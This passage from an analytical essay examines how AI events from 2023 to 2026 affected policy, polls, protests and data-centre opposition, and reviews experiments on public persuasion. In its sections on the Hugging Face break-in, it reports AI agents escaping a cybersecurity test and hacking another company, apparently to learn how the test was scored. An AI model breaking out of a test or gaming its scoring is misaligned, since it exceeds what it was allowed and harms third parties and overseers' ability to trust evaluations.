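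### What governments did, and what ChatGPT caused

Companies reacted first, racing to compete with one another. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar deal with OpenAI in January 2023 and put a chatbot into its Bing search engine in February. The *New York Times* reported that Google's chief executive had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. American officials were already competing with China over AI, and had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT therefore didn't cause that policy, though it surely made the chips seem more important.

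Italy acted fastest among governments. On 31 March 2023 its data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. Its reasons included the lack of a legal basis for collecting so much training data, the absence of an age check, and a recent leak of users' information. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored access on 28 April after adding clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The regulator relied on a European privacy law that had applied since 2018, and it had already issued a similar order against the companion chatbot Replika in February.

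The European Union's AI Act was also well under way. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, with rules that depended on a system's purpose, such as screening job applicants. Member governments had noticed that these rules were poorly suited to models with many uses, and the draft they agreed on 6 December 2022 included provisions on general-purpose AI. They had negotiated it for months, so ChatGPT, released six days earlier, can't have been the reason for those provisions.

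But that draft left most of the details for later. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 gave the makers of large models specific duties, and the final deal in December kept many of them. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its maker must then test it for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. France, Germany and Italy had tried to replace these duties with self-regulation, partly to protect European start-ups. Without ChatGPT, the European Union would almost certainly still have passed an AI Act, but probably with much weaker rules for general-purpose models.

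In the United States, seven leading developers accepted White House safety guidelines in July 2023, and Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer set up a bipartisan working group that year to draft regulation, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence helping companies set retail prices*. Congress passed no general law on AI. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share their safety test results.

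Biden's officials had been working on AI before ChatGPT, and in October 2022 they published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and unfair automated decisions. The reporting duty for very powerful models in Biden's October 2023 executive order was new, so it owed more to ChatGPT's release and the warnings that followed. The duty was easy to undo, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

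The strongest evidence of an effect is the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, since no government had planned anything like it a year earlier. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious harm. The Option Space credits ChatGPT with opening the policy window for the summit and the new AI safety institutes, but notes that the declaration was not binding. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced the summit in June, about a week after the extinction statement. The statement may therefore have been the more immediate trigger, though it would have reached far fewer people if ChatGPT had not made AI front-page news.

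Around the time of the summit, Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. The American one survived the repeal of Biden's order, though in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities. This fits Downs's remark that such institutions usually last.

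## AI events, polls and protests in 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT made Americans more worried about AI without making it a political priority. Four events in 2025 and 2026 seemed more likely to make it one. A Chinese company released a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, AI agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and researchers at Anthropic warned in public that AI could kill everyone. Each event got a strong reaction from a fairly small group, mostly a different one each time, and none brought out a large crowd.

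### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before it answers. It did about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many tests, and anyone could download it for free. On 27 January investors sold off American technology shares, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost about $590 billion in market value, the most any company had ever lost in a day.

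Investors were alarmed partly by a figure that DeepSeek had published a month earlier. On 26 December the company reported that the final training run for an earlier model, V3, took about $5.6 million worth of computing, far less than most people thought American laboratories spent. The figure left out salaries, research and failed experiments. Share prices barely moved until R1 was running in a free app at the top of Apple's American download chart, where anyone could compare it with ChatGPT. R1 was also a better model than V3, so ease of use doesn't fully explain the reaction.

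Most political and industry leaders responded by calling for faster AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to bring forward some releases, and on 31 January the company added a new reasoning model to the free version of ChatGPT. Some regulators and politicians sought restrictions, but on DeepSeek or China rather than on AI in general. Italy's data protection regulator blocked DeepSeek's app, Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices, and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a law to cut off cooperation with China on AI.

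This race response is easy to exaggerate. The $500 billion Stargate data-centre project and Trump's order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, two of the boldest American moves that month, came on 21 and 23 January, before the crash. Work on both must have started before R1 came out. Meta and Microsoft kept to spending plans they had already announced. Congress passed nothing like the space and education laws of 1958.

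DeepSeek evidently didn't turn the wider public against AI. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 31% of Americans thought in 2025 that AI does more harm than good, down from 40% in 2023. But Gallup's yearly question is about AI in general, so it wouldn't detect a worry that was only about China.

### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

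OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Gwern had argued that anyone who wants to dismiss a warning shot can do so, but OpenAI, which had the strongest motive to dismiss this one, didn't. Nobody seriously disputed that AI agents were responsible. By the standards of theories of protest, attribution was about as clear as it ever gets.

The people who reacted were mostly professionals. METR's investigators published within weeks. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). A state can bring such a case without pressure from voters. Campaigners used the story to recruit, and researchers later presented it to focus groups.

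Most people had little reason to feel affected by the attack. Few Americans outside the software industry used Hugging Face, and the attack caused no petrol queues like those that followed the Colonial Pipeline attack.

### Two events on 8 September 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know for generations whether a smooth flow can ever break down. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

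Mathematicians reacted within days. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, September 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that companies were using famous problems as a benchmark, when mathematicians are after understanding and solving a problem is only a proxy for it. Credit was also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken up a method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) describes the Leiden Declaration, in which thousands of mathematicians reserve credit for humans.

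Younger mathematicians were worried about their careers. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Upset people are probably more likely to fill in such a survey, so 70% may be too high for the whole profession. But nearly all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds more AI-generated results, and their mood is unlikely to have improved since.

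The mathematicians had a personal stake, an identifiable opponent and public sympathy from their most famous colleagues. Hollywood's striking writers had all this too, but the studios needed the writers, whereas OpenAI doesn't need any mathematician's permission to run its agents. Unionized graduate students bargain with their universities, which didn't cause the problem. A declaration was therefore close to the strongest action mathematicians could take.

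Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the same day as the Navier–Stokes proof, and said he was leaving because he was frightened. His warning probably reached far more people than the proof did, although only the proof showed AI doing something new. Readers could understand his warning without the years of training needed to follow the proof.

The visible reaction to Coxon came mostly from experts and officials, though tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter discusses in *What's In A Name?*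 (November 2026). The warnings may not have prompted these measures. Three weeks is a short time to negotiate such an accord from nothing, and the Hugging Face break-in had given officials a reason to start in the summer.

### How many people marched

The protests of 2026 that were directly about advanced AI were small, and nobody agrees exactly how small.

| Date | Place | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
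| 28 February | London | More than 300, according to an organiser; "thousands", according to a volunteer |
| 17 September | San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 21 November | London | Accounts range from hundreds to about 1,000 |
| 5 December | London | Hundreds |

If 1,000 people came to the November march in London, the marches there had roughly tripled in size since February, which would suggest that the summer and autumn brought in new people. If only a few hundred came, the marches had hardly grown. Newspaper counts and organisers' counts are too rough to settle this.

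The low San Francisco turnout so soon after Coxon's post is also hard to interpret, because the rally was on a Thursday and aimed at a business conference, while all three London marches were on Saturdays. A weekend march with a few weeks of preparation would have been a fairer test.

Even the highest turnout figures are small next to the number of people who signed up online. PauseAI's campaign gained "tens of thousands" of supporters in September, which means at least 20,000. If everyone who marched in London in November had been one of them, which is surely not the case, at most one in twenty of the new supporters marched. This is what we would expect from Olson's argument about collective action.

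### What people told pollsters

Opinion polls on AI became much more common in 2026. Each pollster asked a different question, so the useful comparisons are between answers to the same question at different times. These trends differ between pollsters. In Pew's polls, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has been flat since 2023. Gallup's figures fell and then rose. In YouGov's polls, negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026).

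Two organisations besides Pew repeated their questions closely enough to compare the results. Gallup runs a yearly survey with Bentley University and its own annual poll of workers, which Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about AI from 17 February to 20 March 2026 and again from 16 June to 19 July, with full results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table also includes a single reading from a poll of likely voters on 9 to 13 July, from Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026).

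| Question | Earlier answers | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup: whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts | More harm: 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| Gallup: how AI will affect the number of US jobs over ten years | Fewer jobs: 73% in 2025 | 79% in 2026 |
| Gallup, workers only: whether they worry that technology could make their job obsolete | About 20% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
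| Annenberg: what "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S. will be" over ten years | Negative: 42% in February–March | 39% in June–July |
| Annenberg: whether government has done too little, too much or the right amount to regulate AI | Too little: 65% in February–March | 68% in June–July |
| Puck: whether AI will be "more helpful or harmful for humanity" | None in this table | Harmful 39%, helpful 38% in July |

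The share of adults who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, which only returned it to its 2023 level. The rise was larger among 18- to 29-year-olds, from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Young people use AI more than older people do, so this counts against the expectation that familiarity will win people over. A majority of adults, 52%, still say AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

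Annenberg's two surveys show no significant change in general views of AI over four months, which was long enough for several major model releases. This is unusually good evidence of stability because 1,241 people answered both surveys, so the pollsters could compare each person's answers as well as the averages.

Question wording can change poll results more than any event did. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for Democrats, contains two nearly identical questions. When the firm asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked about the "future development" of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic.

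Nearly eight in ten people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but far fewer worry about their own. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% of adults worried about losing their job or having their hours reduced because of AI. Another 30% weren't working, so the share among people with jobs was about 41% (29 out of 70). Worry was highest among 30- to 49-year-olds, at 44% of that age group.

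One poll result suggests that mentioning AI adds to people's worry about losing work. In March 2026, 52% of Blue Rose Research's respondents were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned about this happening because of AI. If respondents were making consistent forecasts, the second figure could not be higher, since anyone who loses a job to AI has also lost a job. The four-point gap could be partly chance, but figures like these are still not reliable estimates of how many people expect to be out of work.

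### A low priority, though a rising one

When voters have to choose between issues, very few choose AI. Gallup found that the share of Americans who named the advancement of computers and technology as the country's most important problem was 1% in April 2026 and rounded to zero in every other month from January to July. The autumn figure was 1%.

People who answer an open question may not think of AI, so pollsters also offer lists. Puck's poll gave likely voters 16 issues to choose from. In July, only 2% picked AI as the biggest issue, and another 2% put it second. The figures were the same in May, according to Puck's *May 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). In a May survey of 1,500 likely voters in closely contested congressional districts, 1% thought AI should be the top priority for Congress, according to Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026).

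All of these came before the Hugging Face story had spread and before the September warnings, but the autumn polls look similar. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported on 29 October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. Gallup had asked about 11 issues, and half of Americans called the economy and healthcare extremely important, with Iran at 47% (每经网, 2026, *最新民调：美国选民对中期选举关注度创历史新高*). *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) listed immigration and crime as the other leading concerns, and AI wasn't among them. In the last days before the vote, 48% of registered voters told Reuters and Ipsos that the cost of living was the top issue (Lange, 2026, *Factbox-Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*).

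Senior congressional staff also doubted that AI would be a priority for voters. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in November. 6% mentioned AI or data centres, while 93% mentioned inflation and the cost of living. If legislators' advisers think AI won't be a priority for voters, a warning from experts has to persuade legislators on its merits.

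Blue Rose Research's findings were more encouraging for campaigners. AI ranked only 29th of the 39 issues it tracked, but had risen in importance more than any other over the past year. AI's low rank may not last, because issues can rise quickly when something connects them to what people already care about. The firm thinks voters see AI and the cost of living as one problem, a rigged economy. That conclusion suits a firm that sells economic messages to Democrats, but it fits what happened with data centres, where AI became a question about people's electricity bills.

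### Data centres, where people did organize

In August 2025, 43% of Americans supported having a data centre near them and 42% opposed it, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* (2026). By May 2026, seven in ten opposed one, and 48% of all Americans opposed it strongly, according to Jones's Gallup report *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026). In June 2026, Volcovici and Lange found that only one in three approved of the fast pace of construction.

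The jump from 42% to 70% is probably exaggerated, because different pollsters worded these questions differently. The best measure is again from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked mostly the same people the same question both times. Its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to "the construction of new data centers in your area" rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Answers to the other AI questions that the center repeated changed much less.

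Annenberg's figures are lower than Gallup's partly because Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and in spring 30% did. Another 49% were opposed, which is 70% of those who took a side and the same as Gallup's result. The distance given in the question also matters. A Politico poll in July asked about a data centre within three miles of home and found only 53% of Kamala Harris's voters and 33% of Trump's opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. "Seven in ten" is therefore near the top of the range, but opponents are well ahead of supporters in nearly every recent poll.

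This opinion has led to action on a much larger scale than the AI marches. Fortune counted 833 local opposition groups. If each had only ten active members, that would be more than 8,000 people, several times the highest estimate for any of the marches. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* shows a packed meeting in New Jersey cheering a woman who told officials to end a project or resign. Axios reported that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first three months of 2026. New York and Texas have paused permits for large ones. Levy (2026) wrote in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* that the opposition had changed the election landscape.

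A data centre has a known site near people's homes and a council or zoning board that can refuse permission, as did Harvard's laboratory in the Cambridge dispute. The Hugging Face break-in and the Navier–Stokes proof had neither.

It is less clear whether these protesters are also afraid of AI. In Annenberg's data, 29% of the heaviest AI users expect it to have a negative effect on the country, against 54% of people who never use it, yet the two groups oppose local data centres almost equally, at 60% and 64%. Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points while general views of AI stayed the same, so a change in those views can't have caused the rise. Energy costs are a more likely cause. Khatib reports that energy prices in September were 20.4% higher than a year earlier, though the Iran war is probably part of the reason.

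People under 30 are the most opposed to data centres, at 70%, and the most pessimistic about AI. For some of them, a planning dispute may be the only way to oppose AI politically. An organiser who wanted to turn the data-centre movement into a movement for limits on AI itself would probably start with them. So far, few local groups seem to have begun campaigning for such limits.

### What the timing can show

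Search interest in AI regulation rose after a teenager's suicide in 2025 but not after the experts' letters. The best-known case that year was that of a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT. He died in April, and in August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him.

Jasper and Poulsen's idea of moral shock fits this case well. There was one victim, a family that spoke in public, and a company to blame, and any parent whose child used a chatbot could imagine the same thing happening at home. The famous people who signed the letters had no victim to point to, and they were asking the public to worry about everyone, which is harder than worrying about one person.

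But the search data is limited evidence. Search figures usually measure interest relative to other searches, not the number of people searching, and they don't show whether those people wanted more regulation or less. The suicide also set off official activity on regulation. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and parents testified to the Senate, and in October California passed a law on these chatbots. Someone who searched for "AI regulation" that autumn may have been reacting to the death or looking up a law they had seen on the news.

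Dates are most useful for ruling causes out. Stargate can't have been a response to a stock-market crash that came six days later. Annenberg's second survey ended on 19 July 2026, so it can't reflect the September warnings. Gallup's salience figure rose from below 0.5% in July to 1% in autumn, but that rise is too close to rounding error to attribute to any cause.

They are much worse at distinguishing between causes that come close together, as the warnings, the proof and the hacking stories did in September 2026. Yearly polls make this harder. Gallup's harm figure rose at some point between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, a period that included dozens of model releases, a wave of layoffs that companies blamed on AI, and many new data centres.

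A better method is to take a survey that was already under way when an event happened and compare the people interviewed before it with those interviewed after. Gallup's monthly poll usually runs for the first two or three weeks of the month, so September's interviews probably took place both before and after the 8th. But only about 1% of people gave a technology answer that autumn, which is roughly ten people in a sample of about 1,000 and far too few to split into two groups. The method would work better with a question like Pew's, where about half the sample gives the answer of interest, though it still couldn't separate the effect of Coxon's resignation from that of a theorem that came out the same day.

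## Experiments on how people respond

Experiments can separate causes that polls can't, because researchers choose at random who sees what. Since 2023, researchers have used this method several times to test how headlines, speeches and hands-on use change people's views of AI. They have much less often checked whether anyone then took action.

### Trying the technology

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment on how using AI affects people's politics. In July 2023, the researchers recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts. Everyone did three office-style tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

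The researchers had publicly registered their predictions that using ChatGPT would make people more negative about AI and more afraid for their jobs, but neither happened. The ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think that AI benefits people like them and does more good than harm. It was 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. Fear of losing one's own job, whether to a machine or to somebody with better technical skills, did not change on average. Yet the group became more supportive of government retraining schemes and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues think these participants expected to be fine themselves but worried about other workers.

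The main weakness is that everyone in the experiment already had an account, so the people ChatGPT was most likely to astonish had probably tried it, though 23% said they never used it. The tasks, such as tidying up an email, also showed AI at its most helpful, and the AI of July 2023 was far weaker than today's agents. Gallup's polls show that Americans under 30, who use AI more than older Americans, have since turned against it faster. The experiment recorded only opinions, not political action.

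Massimo Anelli and three co-authors showed workers videos of language models performing the task those workers did most often. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that the videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This experiment is probably the closest anyone has come to testing a demonstration with a personal stake, though it again measured opinions.

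### Why AI has not divided the parties

Battiston and colleagues wanted to know why politicians hadn't made AI a partisan issue. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious politician's statement about AI and jobs, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, compared with reading nothing.

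| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 points | Down 3.0 points |
| Balanced | Up 4.0 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | Up 0.8 points, which could easily be chance |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, fits the results for the optimistic and balanced statements. But the pessimistic statement, which a campaigner would be most likely to use, left people about as willing to sign as before, even though it persuaded them that the government should do something.

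The statements did not polarize people because each one mainly moved those who had started on the other side. Optimists who read the pessimistic statement began to mention job losses, and pessimists who read the optimistic one wanted less intervention. A speech about AI therefore tends to bring people's views closer together, which is of little use to a party looking for an issue to mobilize its own voters. Battiston and colleagues add that nobody knows yet who will gain or lose from AI, so parties don't know which voters to make promises to.

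The study predates DeepSeek's R1 and the data-centre disputes, so parties may have more to gain from the issue now. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, they found no remaining difference between the groups in policy preferences, although an American election and the collapse of the German government had happened in between.

The study's most useful result is that almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the website. The polling company wouldn't allow the link to appear until the end of the survey, which surely reduced the number of signatures. The researchers also couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows only what people said they would do.

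### Extinction, jobs and children

Campaigners against dangerous AI disagree about whether to talk about extinction or about concerns closer to everyday life. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, favour the second approach. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on AI risk. In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

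Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and in the bottom two themes in most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did fairly well, mostly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This method can only rank messages against one another. One of the six themes has to come last even if all of them would have led people to protest, or none would. The study had no control group that saw no messages, and it gave participants no chance to sign or join anything. Each theme was also represented by only three messages. One odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have been neutral.

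In the same project's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The Hollywood writers had the same worry, but their union and expiring contract gave them a way to act on it. A message about jobs, like the one that did best in the project's tests, may therefore produce little action among people who have no such organization.

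Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as bias, misinformation and lost work. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about either extinction, AI's present harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

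The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third). Worry about present harms didn't fall consistently, and it stayed higher than worry about extinction throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign that the headlines distracted them from those harms. But that result narrowly missed significance after a correction for the large number of tests, and there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

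The headlines were mild compared with those of a month like September 2026, and the article concentrates on ratings, although the earlier experiments also asked about petitions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the result concerns individuals, so it doesn't settle whether extinction stories distract from other problems by drawing away money, expertise and regulators' time. Unlike a survey respondent, a minister with one AI bill to pass has to choose which problems to address.

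### The Hugging Face story in a focus group

Experiments with headlines leave out an actual event, which might matter most. The best evidence on how people respond to one comes from focus groups rather than experiments. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm held with conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about each part of it.

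The script started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to future catastrophes and ended with proposed regulations. In July, the part about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August the full extent of the break-in at Hugging Face was known, so Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how AI agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants in July had thought the future dangers were conjecture, while those in August saw them as real.

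Most of the August participants had never heard of the break-in until somebody read them an account of it, and many were horrified. By then it was weeks old, and it was one of the clearest warnings AI had yet produced. Kasperson and colleagues would expect many people not to have heard when the news passes mainly through professionals. The result also suggests that an event can be persuasive without having much effect on the public, because somebody still has to tell people about it in a form they understand.

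This result is tentative. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their scores, and participants were not randomly assigned to the July or August script. Swapping the passage also removed three executives as well as adding the break-in, so conservatives who dislike Altman or Musk might have warmed to the script even without the break-in.

The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and the firm replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. News about the break-in was still coming out between the two rounds. Any of this could have caused some of the improvement.

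A proper test would be cheap. Everyone would hear the same script except for one passage, chosen at random by computer, which would contain the executives' warnings, the break-in, both or neither. With a few hundred people in each group, comparing the group that heard only the break-in with the group that heard neither would show what the story adds. Comparing the group that heard only the warnings with the same baseline would show whether the executives did harm.

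Even if the effect is real, it may not matter much for policy. In July, participants supported the six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so disbelief in catastrophe wasn't the obstacle to support. In both rounds, conservatives resisted "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to specific rules. Some conservative men also feared that nothing would stop China if America restrained itself, yet most of these men supported a binding international agreement. The break-in had no foreign culprit, which may be why it didn't make them want to race China.

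In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 American adults a short text about AI's environmental benefits, one about its environmental costs, or no text. They attributed each text to either a scientist or a journalist. Belief that AI helps the environment, measured on a scale from −100 to 100, fell by 29 points with the negative text and rose by 21 with the positive one. Whether the source was a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. Neither worked for an AI company, so the result can't show whether a warning is more persuasive when it comes from an insider such as Jacob Coxon.

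In the same study, the text that lowered belief by 29 points raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only about 5 points on a scale of the same length.

A live event can shift opinion substantially, at least among people who choose to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if advanced AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and the people who knew least about the subject moved most. But the audience's estimate was already high before the event, there was no comparison group, and some people may just have been agreeing with the speaker. The study also did not record what attendees did afterward.

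### Changing minds and prompting action

The strongest evidence on action comes from research on a different question, how well AI can persuade people. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, run in September 2025 and March 2026. Each participant had a typed conversation of about seven minutes with an AI model. Most talked to a model instructed to persuade them to sign a real petition for a cause such as nuclear disarmament, protecting trees or better treatment of pigs. The control group talked to a model about something neutral, such as recycling. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate site.

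The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, large effects comparable to those of doorstep canvassers. The effect on attitudes was smaller, with support for the petition rising by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment.

The researchers compared 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and eight in the second, and found little relation between how much a version changed people's attitudes and how much it increased signing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping them plan when, where and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine every technique increased it by 23.7.

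Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilization, and campaigns have long treated them as separate tasks.

With only fifteen conversation types to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate link between the two effects. Their analysis of who changed was exploratory, meaning they hadn't committed to it in advance. None of the petitions was about AI safety. Participants were paid to sit through the conversation, and signing a petition takes little effort. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that it would be easy to get people to listen for seven minutes outside a paid survey.

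Still, if the pattern holds for AI, a technical demonstration could shift public opinion a long way without leading anyone to protest, unless an organization is ready to contact its existing sympathizers at the same time. People mostly learn from a demonstration that something is possible, and those who doubted it learn the most. They may answer a pollster differently afterward, but they are also the least likely to join a march. The people most likely to march already believed in the danger, so they learn little from the demonstration and instead need someone to tell them when and where to march.

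A rough calculation shows how few of the people persuaded by a technical demonstration might go on to protest. Suppose a demonstration made an extra 10% of the population willing to sign a petition, which would be an enormous effect. If they followed through as often as the people in Battiston and colleagues' survey, about 7% of them would sign, or 0.7% of the population. At most one in twenty of PauseAI's new British supporters marched in November 2026. If the signers marched at that rate, 0.035% of the population would turn out, or about 3,000 people in a city of nine million. That would be a respectable march, but most of the city wouldn't notice it. The rates come from different countries and campaigns, and the one for marching is an upper limit, so the true number could easily be much lower.

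### The missing experiment

None of the eight studies in the table tests what a demonstration makes people do. Such a test needs three parts, and five of the studies have at least one, but none has all three.

| Study | Random groups | People watched or used AI as the thing being tested | Counted real political action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haslberger and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Battiston and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, but not by group |
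| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | No | Petition questions, outside the main results |
| Engagious | No | No | No |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | No | No | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Yes | No, the AI argued for other causes | Yes |

A better experiment would randomly divide people into three groups. The first would watch a live demonstration of an AI system doing something most of them thought impossible, such as breaking into a test website the researchers had built. The second would read an accurate account of the same result. The third would watch the same system do something ordinary, which would show how much of the effect comes from spending half an hour with an AI. The demonstration would have to be real, because a staged one would test people's reaction to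 a trick.

Within each group, a random half would also get an invitation from a local organization to a public meeting on a particular date. This would directly test the old dispute over whether events or organizations mobilize people. If McCarthy and Zald are right, the demonstration should do little without the invitation. If Jasper and Poulsen are right, some people should look for a group to join even without an invitation.

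The researchers would offer everyone two real petitions, one for limits on AI and one for faster development, with the option of signing neither. This would separate a restraint response from a race response, which most existing studies can't do. Two weeks later, the researchers would record at the door who came to the meeting. Six months later, they would check who still belonged to any group.

Cost is probably the reason that nobody has done this. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

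n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

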